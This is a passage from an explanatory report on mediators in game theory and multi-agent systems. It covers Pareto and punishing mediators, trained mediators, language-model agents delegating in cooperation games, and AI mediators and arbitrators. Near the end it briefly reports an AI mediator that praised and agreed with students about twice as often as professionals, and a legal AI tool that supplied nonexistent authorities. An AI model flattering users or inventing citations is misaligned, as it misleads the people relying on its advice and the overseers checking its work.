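| Adviser | Suggests an action to each player | Hear the suggestion and ignore it |
| Mediator | Acts for the players who delegate | Stay out and choose its own action |
| Arbitrator with binding power | Settles the matter for everyone under its authority | Nothing, once it is under that authority |
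| Central planner | Chooses everyone's action | Nothing |

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, add that a mediator cannot redesign the game, force anyone to pay or forbid any action. A third party that could impose unlimited fines could bring about any outcome, but few real third parties have that power.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator

Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, the game becomes:

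| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the column player cooperates or defects, the row player gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting (4 or 1, respectively). If the column player delegates, the row player gets 3 by delegating but only 1 by defecting. A player who was going to defect therefore loses nothing by delegating, whatever the other player does. When both delegate, each gets 3, and neither gains by opting out.

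The mediator makes the same conditional commitment as the program that cooperates only with copies of itself. The players no longer need to read each other's code, but they must trust the mediator.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the new game, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate. But delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better, so players have little reason to keep defecting.

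### When will everyone delegate?

In a mediated equilibrium, every player delegates to the mediator and none can gain by leaving alone. The equilibrium is strong if no group of players can leave together and make all its members better off.

An example from Davis and colleagues shows why a mediator can achieve more than an adviser. In a version with numbers, ten people each send a job to one of two machines. The slow machine always takes 1.1 minutes. The fast one takes no time if it has at most nine jobs, and 1 minute if it has all ten. The fast machine is better for each person whatever the others do, so everyone uses it and they wait 10 minutes in total. An adviser can't change this, because anyone it tells to use the slow machine will ignore the advice.

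A mediator can pick one of the ten jobs at random and send it to the slow machine. The total wait falls to 1.1 minutes, so each person's expected wait is 0.11 minutes. If someone refuses to delegate, the mediator sends the other nine jobs to the fast machine, and the person who refused waits at least 1 minute. Before the draw, everyone therefore prefers to delegate, although the person who loses the draw would like to withdraw afterwards.

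Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. The mediator can choose at random among the best outcomes, so that each player expects an equal share. If a player refuses to use the mediator, the others can always hold that player to an equal share or less. If they couldn't, one player would have a strategy that guaranteed more than an equal share. By symmetry, everyone could use that strategy at once, and the total would exceed the maximum.

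Preventing groups from leaving is harder. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) states that a symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff if it is balanced, meaning the players can divide the gains from cooperation so that no group would do better alone. In a symmetric game with n players, a mediator can also achieve the highest total payoff while withstanding every group of up to k players, as long as n is divisible by k! (the product of the numbers from 1 to k). Otherwise, such an equilibrium is not guaranteed. Tennenholtz notes that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could withstand groups of up to five in any symmetric game they played.

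Results also depend on what the mediator knows. The mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma only needs to know who has delegated. A fully informed mediator sees the other players' actions before it chooses, as it could if it ran the network that carried their messages. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that such a mediator can do more if it can also promise payments. In games where players who choose the same action always get the same payoff, it can make the outcome that is best for the worst-off player stable against deviations by any group, whatever the players outside the group do. It pays nothing if everyone delegates.

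In asymmetric games, a mediator may not achieve the best total outcome for the players. Davis and colleagues studied two jobs of different sizes on two machines, where each machine's delay grows in proportion to its load. The total delay in the best mediated equilibrium can be up to 21% above the minimum, and the best outcome an adviser can sustain can have a total delay up to a third higher than the mediator's. When delay can grow in other ways, a mediator does no better than an adviser in some games with jobs of different sizes.

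A good mediated equilibrium may not be the only one. In Chicken, a mediator that promises to play Dare for any driver who delegates alone can stabilise the same divisions of the total payoff as conditional commitments can, so the choice between (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) becomes a choice between mediators. Carrying out the threat can also hurt the driver who delegated, who gets -9 if the driver who refused also Dares.

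### Punishing those who stay out, or helping those who join

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, argue that such threats make mediators risky to use. They call the standard design a Punishing Mediator. It maximises the total payoff if everyone delegates, but if anyone stays out, it uses the delegating players to minimise that player's payoff. On a restaurant booking platform, for example, it would send every delegating customer to the restaurant chosen by the one customer who stayed out, and most of them would get no table.

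In their alternative, the Pareto Mediator, every player submits an action and says whether it also delegates. If fewer than two players delegate, everyone plays the action they submitted. Otherwise, the mediator takes these steps:

1. It works out what each delegating player would get if everyone played their submitted action.
2. It keeps the actions of the players who did not delegate.
3. It finds every combination of actions for the delegating players that gives each of them at least the payoff from step 1.
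4. It picks the combination with the highest total payoff for the delegating players.

If s is the list of submitted actions and D the set of delegating players, the mediator chooses new actions s′ to

maximise Σ uᵢ(s′) over i in D, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every i in D.

Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both delegate to the mediator and submit "Defect". They would get 1 each, so the mediator makes both cooperate instead, and each gets 3. If one submits "Cooperate" and the other "Defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any change would hurt the defector. The procedure resembles a renegotiation program, which also computes a default outcome and replaces it with a better one, except that here the mediator picks the replacement.

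McAleer and colleagues prove two results for games with two players. First, submitting an action and delegating is never worse than playing the same action without delegating. If the other player stays out, delegating changes nothing, and if the other player delegates, the mediator guarantees at least the payoff that the submitted actions would have given. Second, if neither player randomises, any equilibrium in which both delegate has a total payoff at least as high as any equilibrium of the original game. The first result fails with three or more players, because staying out can then be the better choice whatever the others do.

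### How the two designs performed

McAleer and colleagues tested both designs on simple learning programs that mostly repeated whatever had worked best so far and occasionally tried something else. In random games with two players and two actions each, the Punishing Mediator could match the Pareto Mediator's total payoff. It did worse as they added players or actions, and in games with many actions very few players delegated to it. The Punishing Mediator helps only when everyone delegates at once, which rarely happens while many players are still experimenting.

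The restaurant test used Yelp ratings for 300 restaurants in Massachusetts, with 1 to 10 places each, and customers who had written at least five reviews. The mediator predicted how much each customer would like each restaurant. It then assigned delegating customers to open places, but never to a restaurant with a lower predicted rating than their own choice. When the predictions were accurate, the total payoff almost equalled that of a central planner who assigned everyone.

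The researchers then gave customers strong private tastes that the predictions missed, so the central planner sent many people to restaurants they disliked. The Pareto Mediator did much better because customers could stop delegating, and it still did better than having no mediator. In this test, the freedom to opt out raised the total payoff by limiting the harm a badly informed third party could do.

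The last test was Cleanup, a video game in which two players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Each player decided at the start whether to delegate for the whole game. With the Pareto Mediator, both learned to delegate 100% of the time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two players' rewards were much higher than without a mediator. With the Punishing Mediator, they never learned to delegate. However, when both players delegated, this version of the Pareto Mediator followed a joint strategy trained to maximise their total reward, without checking that each player gained. The test therefore shows that helping works better than punishing, but it does not test the guarantee.

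### What happens in Chicken?

Suppose two drivers delegate to a Pareto Mediator in the game of Chicken where each loses 9 in a crash. If one submits "Dare" and the other "Swerve", the mediator changes nothing, since any change would hurt the driver who dares. It also changes nothing if both submit "Swerve". It changes the actions only if both submit "Dare". The other three outcomes are all better for both drivers than a crash, but each has a total payoff of 6, so the mediator cannot pick one by maximising the total and needs another rule to break the tie.

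If the mediator makes both drivers Swerve when both submit "Dare", submitting "Dare" becomes as safe as it was for drivers who only announced what they would have done. "Dare" then earns 3 or 5, compared with 1 or 3 for "Swerve", so both submit "Dare" and get 3 each. They never crash, and a driver who would often have crashed or yielded is much better off. But a driver who would have won 5 without the mediator now gets 2 less. The mediator guarantees each driver at least what the submitted actions would have given, but without it the winner's rival would have swerved, because a clash would still have been dangerous.

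Who gains depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the mediator instead breaks the tie in favour of the first driver, that driver can submit "Dare" every time and get 5, while the second gets 1.

Even partly reducing the loss from a clash makes drivers bolder, which is the same demand inflation that can make a principal refuse a safe Pareto improvement. If each driver lost 2 in a clash instead of 9, daring would be the better choice whenever the other driver's probability of daring was below 2/5, up from 1/6.

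The Pareto Mediator guarantees uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s), so no player does worse than they would have with the actions the players submitted. A principal deciding whether to allow mediation cares about a different guarantee, that no player does worse than they would have without the mediator. This is uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s⁰), where s⁰ is what the players would have done if there had been no mediator. The two guarantees are equivalent only if the mediator's presence does not affect what the players submit.

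Players still have some protection. When both players in a two-player game delegate, the mediator never picks an outcome if another is better for one and no worse for the other, because that other outcome would have a higher total payoff. So no single outcome they might have reached without the mediator would have been better for both. One player can still end up worse off, and in Chicken it is the driver who would have won.

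Choosing the winner by maximising the total payoff can also favour one driver. If the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for winning, the total is highest when that driver wins, so the mediator awards every clash to the first driver. Doubling all the first driver's payoffs has the same effect, even though it doesn't change that driver's preferences. Drivers therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they care. McAleer and colleagues point out that the mediator could maximise another measure of welfare instead, but each measure favours somebody in some games.

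The theorem that delegating is never worse assumes that players choose at the same time. A driver who can visibly refuse the mediator and commit to Dare makes a real crash possible again. The other driver's best reply is to Swerve, which gives the driver who refused a payoff of 5, but if both drivers try this, they crash.

A third party can also pick the winner in Chicken without driving either car, using a method Tennenholtz describes in which it only promises payments. Suppose it promises the first driver 11 if both Dare and the second driver 3 if both Swerve. The first driver then does better by daring, whether the second dares (2 instead of 1) or swerves (5 instead of 3). The second does better by swerving, whether the first dares (1 instead of -9) or swerves (6 instead of 5). So the first dares, the second swerves, and they get (5, 1) without the third party paying anything. It could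 also have made the second driver win without paying, because the method can bring about any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises.

### Training a mediator

In these designs, someone works out the mediator's plan from a table of payoffs. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a mediator for games where nobody knows the best plan in advance. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They trained the players and the mediator together, with each player learning to maximize only its own reward. In addition to its usual actions, each player could choose to let the mediator act for it.

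The simplest mediator tested maximised the total reward of the players who delegated to it. This was enough to produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a mediator, the players cooperated less than 1% of the time. With one, each player delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate about 98% of the time when both had delegated and almost never when only one had.

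The simple mediator fails when players can benefit from others' cooperation without joining in. Suppose three players each have 1 unit that they can keep or put into a common pot, which doubles in value before all three share it equally. The mediator contributes for everyone who delegates if at least two do. If two delegate, each of them gains 1/3 and the third player gains 4/3. If the third player also delegates, everyone gains 1, so the third player stays out.

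To prevent this, the researchers gave the mediator two constraints. Write V(i | C) for the reward that player i can expect when the players in group C delegate. On average over the groups that form,

- V(i | C) ≥ V(i | C without i) for a player who delegates, so joining is worthwhile
- V(i | C with i) ≥ V(i | C) for a player who stays out, so staying out is not more profitable than joining

The mediator estimates rewards for players inside and outside the group, so it can compare a player's reward with what that player would have got by choosing differently. Each constraint has a weight in the mediator's goal. The weight rises when the mediator estimates that its plan violates the constraint, and falls when the plan more than satisfies it.

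In the game with the common pot, the mediator should ideally contribute only 75% of the time when two players delegate, which gives a player who stays out an expected payoff of 1, the same as from joining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues say this does not punish outsiders, because the mediator only cooperates less often when the group is incomplete. But this still lowers the outsider's payoff, and the researchers themselves later describe the learned behaviour as punishing free-riders.

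The constraints mattered most in larger groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the players' average reward was:

| Players | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

With 25 players, 12% delegated to the simple mediator and 93% to the one with constraints.

### How long does delegation last?

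Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long players had to delegate for. In a version of the common-pot game with three players and ten rounds, the average reward with the constrained mediator was 0.48 when players could leave after every round and 0.99 when they had to decide at the start whether to delegate for all ten.

A two-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the length of delegation matters. In the first round, mutual cooperation gives one player −1 and the other 4. In the second, it gives each player 2. Mutual defection gives both players 0 in either round. The player who loses in the first round delegated only 1% of the time when it could decide separately for each round, but 99% of the time when it had to decide for both together, because it gained 1 overall. Longer delegation lets the mediator offset an early loss with a later gain, but the player can't leave in between if that gain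 begins to look doubtful.

The constraints also do little to determine how the players share the gains. In another variant, mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second player can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first player 5 and the second 0. The simple mediator chose the sacrifice because it has the highest total payoff, so the second player refused to delegate. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time. The first player's expected payoff rose from 1 to about 3.2, and the second player's from 1 to about 1.2. Both had a reason to delegate, but the first player got more than 90% of the combined gain.

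### After 2023

These experiments used small neural networks trained from scratch on simple games. Later researchers have changed the mediator's role in several ways. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) let the mediator choose only who moves first. In their example, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Whoever decides first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they play repeatedly, a mediator can alternate the first move so that neither falls behind. The trained mediator also takes past rewards into account, so it can let players who have acted fairly lead again. This approach addresses who gains while taking very little control from the players, but it suits only games where moving first matters.

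Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) remove the mediator in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. Each player proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the proposals become binding; otherwise, everyone acts freely. In their tests, this method earned higher rewards than mediated reinforcement learning. They also object that mediators rely on a benevolent third party, which may be ineffective when the players' interests clash sharply with the group's. Their method still needs an enforcer for the commitments, but it doesn't influence what the players agree to.

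*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) combines a mediator with payments between the players. It points out that a player who does not know the others' payoffs cannot predict what they will do if it withdraws, so it may not believe their threats. In *CoopEval* (2026) and *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), the players are language models that design the mediators and vote on which one to use.

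## Do language-model agents cooperate more when a mediator is available?

Language-model agents cooperate much more when a mediator is available in the simple games where researchers have tested this. *CoopEval* was, as far as its authors know, the first experiment in which language models could delegate to a mediator. The models also had to design the mediator, so the experiment tests whether self-interested agents can both build and use one.

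### The games and the mechanisms

The experiment uses four games in which all the players do better if everyone cooperates, but self-interested reasoning leads them to defect:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- **Public goods game.** This is the three-player common-pot game from the previous section, but here the pot grows by half instead of doubling.
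- **Traveller's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder gets the lower number minus 2.
- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If they invest and share, each gets 10, but the second player can keep all 20.

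The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. None of them is among the best models of late 2026. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

Mediation worked in three steps:

1. Each agent proposed a rule stating what the mediator would play if one player delegated, if two did, and so on. The mediator had to play the same action for everyone who delegated.
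2. The agents saw all the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw settled ties.
3. Each agent saw the winning rule and chose between delegating and playing for itself.

The agents designed contracts in the same way. A contract listed a payment to or from the other players for each action, and it took effect only if everyone signed. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

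In theory, mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in these games, so differences in the results come from how the models used these mechanisms. The software carried out the winning mediator's rule exactly, and every player knew all the payoffs, so the experiment measures whether agents can make good use of a trustworthy mediator but not whether they can recognise one.

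### How much cooperation rose

The researchers converted payoffs to a scale on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Converting their results for each game in the same way gives these averages across the six models:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
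| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, these averages are also cooperation rates, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total payoff. Mediation raised the share of cooperative moves from 10% to 83% in the first game and from 3% to 47% in the second. In the Trust Game, the total payoff depends only on whether the first player invests, which happened 9% of the time without a mechanism and 81% of the time with a mediator.

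Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Across the four games, the average score was 0.072 without a mechanism, 0.695 with mediation and 0.801 with contracts. Most of the gap between mediation and contracts comes from the public goods game, where a third player makes mediation harder. If two of the six models often fail to delegate, 56% of randomly chosen pairs will include at least one of them, compared with 70% of groups of three.

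The models' written reasoning suggests that they remained self-interested. GPT-5.2 classified the reasons they gave, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and finding an equilibrium. Higher cooperation did not require the agents to care about each other's principals, unlike when developers build agents to give weight to a rival's interests.

The researchers also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, the average score fell to 0.02. With mediation, contracts or repetition, it rose above 0.99. Kovařík feared that this kind of selection would favour aggressive agents under safe Pareto improvements. Selection works against them under a mediator that defects when only one player delegates, because an agent that doesn't delegate gives up the gains from cooperation.

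However, everyone can see which outcome to aim for in these games. The researchers also tested a Stag Hunt, where mediation raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.71 out of 5, but both players prefer the same equilibrium in that game too. None of the games resembles Chicken, where the players prefer different equilibria. A mediator that must play the same action for everyone who delegates also could not carry out an agreement that one driver Swerves while the other Dares.

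### How agents fail to use a mediator

Some agents proposed bad rules. For example, a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates to this mediator, the other gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and 3 by staying out and defecting, so it is not an equilibrium for both to delegate. A sample prompt in *CoopEval* shows this rule winning a vote.

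In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, delegation by every player was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed rules. The rate was about 22% lower in the Traveller's Dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed to make full delegation an equilibrium in both of these games, and Qwen's often failed in the Traveller's Dilemma. GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game, so a fairly strong model can still design a poor mediator for three players.

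Voting filters out some of these designs, since one good proposal is enough if the agents choose it. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, but the public goods game with mediation was an exception. Approval voting gives weak protection against careless voters, because if the agents approve a good rule and a bad one equally, a random draw between them may pick the bad one.

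After the vote, GPT-4o and Qwen often declined to delegate to the mediator even when the winning rule made it worthwhile. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that delegating was at least as good as any other choice, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Agents accepted winning contracts more reliably, and the best action was easier to see once a contract was in force. The researchers think this explains why contracts did better than mediators in a mix of models, and why the two did about equally well once selection had removed the weaker models.

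### Mediators in a marketplace

A mediator could be more useful in a market, where agents trade repeatedly and can cheat on each deal. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* adapts the design-and-vote scheme to a simulated market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. Agents barter with their neighbours and can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

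The agents chose a mediator at the start. Under its rule, the mediator could carry out a trade on the proposed terms, split the difference or cancel the trade, depending on whether one or both sides delegated. Each agent then decided whether to delegate each trade, and if both did, neither could cheat.

The simulation ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. The researchers added 4 saboteurs after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. These were simple programs that always cheated. The totals below add up the honest agents' average gain in each round:

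| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out delegated trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring | Agents drop trading partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn each other about cheats | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
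| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed deal pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to bring a case | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation performed best, 29% ahead of communication alone, and it was already ahead before any saboteurs arrived. Contracts, the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, did worse than having no mechanism. In the marketplace, agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with communication alone. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was twice the value of one traded unit. The contrast suggests that the effort of using a mechanism can matter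 as much as the incentives it creates.

The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers ran each condition only once. In a later test, they replaced the simple saboteurs with language models given basic instructions to cause harm, and the honest agents' total rose by 14%. The paper suggests that these saboteurs made useful trading partners, but the rise could also be due to chance. So could mediation's lead over rewiring, which was only 15%.

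The prompts also helped mediation. They told agents that delegating was their "strongest tool against defection", and the sample answer for the design stage gave them a sensible rule, which was to carry out a trade if both sides delegated and cancel it if only one did. The simulation therefore gives little evidence that agents can design a mediator for trade without guidance.

The most effective saboteurs attacked trust between honest traders. They cited a real trade and added a suspicion that nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Together with offers designed to waste the honest agents' goods, this lowered the honest agents' total by 13.3%, to 1,350. The agents still gained from trading in every round. The paper concludes that mediation is robust to attack, but it doesn't report the comparison that its own definition of robustness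 requires, with a market that has no mechanism and faces the same attack. The saboteurs also arrived after the vote on the mediator's rule, so the test doesn't show whether they could have got a bad rule adopted.

### When the language model is the mediator

In both experiments, agents chose the mediator's rule and ordinary software carried it out. A language model can also mediate in the everyday sense, by suggesting a deal that the parties can reject.

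*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of mediation with direct negotiation. Two agents started with different stocks of two goods and valued them differently. In direct negotiation, they exchanged up to eight messages, each seeking its own gain. In the mediated version, a third copy of the same model proposed one trade that would maximise their total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. The study ran both versions on the same 30 markets with four models.

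Whether mediation or direct negotiation worked better depended on what the participants knew. When the mediator knew exactly how much each side valued the goods, the total gain came close to the maximum. When it knew only how each side ranked the goods, or nothing about their values, direct negotiation did better because the agents could learn about each other as they talked. In direct negotiation, total gains were higher when agents knew only each other's rankings than when they knew each other's exact values. This suggests giving sensitive information to the mediator and keeping it from the rival. But the mediated and direct negotiations also differed in their instructions, goals and number of messages, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

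A study with people found no clear effect on whether disputes end in agreement. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the angry buyer. The two sides argued about a refund, their negative reviews of each other and apologies, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or none:

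| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

Differences of this size would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.53). The AI mediator's interventions reduced the negative emotion in sellers' messages from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. With only about 50 disputes in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on agreement.

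An AI mediator may also make people less flexible. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) had 38 students prepare for a dispute between flatmates by talking to either an AI or a professional mediator. Students who talked to the AI came to see the disputed issues as more important, by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a professional came to see them as less important, by 0.36 points. The AI had agreed with or praised the students about twice as often as the professionals did, though the researchers later brought this down to the professionals' level by changing the prompt. The students didn't go on to negotiate, so it isn't clear whether the firmer positions would have led to worse results.

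### What did each side gain?

Total cooperation can rise even when one principal loses. Erdogan and colleagues studied direct negotiation between two copies of GPT-6 Sol in markets where the second agent had more to gain from bargaining hard. When both agents learned each other's exact values, the second gained an extra 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first lost 22.5%. The researchers do not give the same breakdown for mediated trades. An agent that can reject the mediator's proposal can avoid a deal worse than no trade, but it may still get less than it would have by bargaining directly.

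*CoopEval* comes closest to measuring what each principal gains, because it reports each model's payoff with and without a mediator. Averaged over the four games, the scores were:

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
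| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | -0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Every model's average payoff rose under mediation in each of the four games, but GPT-4o's score rose by about half as much as those of Claude and the two Gemini models. A principal with a less capable agent therefore benefited less from the same mediator. Because these are averages over many partners, they do not show that both sides gained in every pairing.

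Contracts can move payoffs from one player to another, which makes losses more likely. Claude's average payoff in the public goods game fell from 1.04 without a mechanism to 0.85 with contracts, even though the group did much better. Claude's results varied so much between repetitions that the fall may be due to chance. The version of Gemini without reasoning scored above 1 with contracts, so it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated.

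The marketplace study reports only the honest agents' average gain and how unequal their gains were. On a scale where 0 means every agent gained equally, inequality was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under governance. Some agents therefore benefited much more than others from having a mediator, but the figures do not show whether any would have been better off without one.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) simulated negotiations between several parties and used GPT-4.1 to score how far they agreed, partly from their tone and willingness to compromise. In the hardest setting, agreement rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed to notice social and emotional problems and by 7.01% with a generic one. The study did not measure payoffs, and the agreement score would also rise if the mediator talked a party into a bad concession.

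Hale and Gratch scored each side separately, according to how much it cared about each issue. As the two sides' priorities differed more, sellers' scores with the AI mediator rose relative to their scores with a human one (p = 0.04). The effect for buyers was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.16). This analysis left out the disputes with no mediator, so it doesn't show whether either side gained from having one.

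## What must be true of a mediator before rivals can trust it?

In the experiments with language models, ordinary software carried out the mediator's rule exactly, so the agents could rely on the mediator to do what it announced. Rival firms or states would need to establish this before letting a third party act for them. They would also need to know that the mediator favours neither side, that it will find out what each side wants without leaking that information, and that they can leave.

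Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private dispute-resolution provider, has offered an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft award (Mayer Brown, 2025). The award normally binds both sides, so the system is an arbitrator, not a mediator in the game-theoretic sense, but the parties need many of the same assurances.

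### Keeping its word

How a mediator would act in rare cases can matter more than how it usually acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players delegate because the mediator has promised to defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. If both always delegate, nobody sees whether it would keep that promise. A long record of good conduct is therefore weak evidence that it would, and the parties need to inspect the mediator's rule itself.

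If the mediator is ordinary software, its operator can publish the program along with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. Some chips can also sign a statement of which program they are running, so each side can check that it is the one they have read. The parties must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever tells the program which players have delegated. This kind of proof is less useful for a language model. It shows that nobody has swapped the model for another, but even someone with a complete copy cannot be sure how the model will rule in a new dispute.

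The arbitration service relies on human review instead. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AI system makes a "preliminary decision", and a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing the award.

A Quebec case, which did not involve the American service, shows how a human can fail to check an AI system's work. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. A sole arbitrator had dismissed a claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars because it came too late. None of the legal authorities he cited existed. He said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and trusted what it gave him. In April 2026, the court annulled the award, ruling that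 he had improperly delegated his decision. It accepted that arbitrators may use AI to assist them, and said an award can survive minor errors of this kind.

This arbitrator did not look up a court decision, which would have taken minutes. Checking whether an AI system has properly weighed a large file of evidence takes much longer, and the American service normally allows five business days between the parties' last comments and the award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see the AI system's summaries of the case but not its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator has changed. The arbitrator's signature makes somebody responsible for the award but does not prove that anybody checked the reasoning.

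### Favouring neither side

A mediator can follow its announced rule exactly and still be biased, because the rule itself may favor one side. In Chicken, for instance, the Pareto Mediator resolves a clash in favor of whichever driver has the larger payoffs. An auditor can at least test a software mediator by submitting the same dispute twice with the parties' names swapped and comparing the results, which is hard to do with a human judge.

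This test catches favouritism towards a particular company, but not towards a type of party. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that developers trained the system on the association's past construction awards and that human experts refined it. If those awards were too generous to contractors, the system could learn the same bias, and comparing its decisions with past awards would not reveal it.

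Neutrality also depends on who supervises the system. Under the 2026 rules, the AI Arbitrator uses the association's list to select the human arbitrator who will review its work. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AI system also chooses the replacement. Only the association may interpret the rules, and the parties agree that neither it nor the human arbitrator is liable for errors. The parties therefore rely mainly on the association's reputation and the courts.

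A tool that is open to everyone can still help one side more. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party privately get a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. This could encourage settlements by showing a party that its case is weak. But a company with many similar disputes could also learn which arguments work on the system, while an opponent with a single dispute would have less reason to make the effort.

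### A machine with two owners

Rivals who don't trust an outside operator could build or buy the system together. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied what such a system should do when its owners disagree about facts as well as aims. He proved that giving each owner a fixed weight and maximising the weighted sum of their payoffs can be inefficient when the owners have different beliefs.

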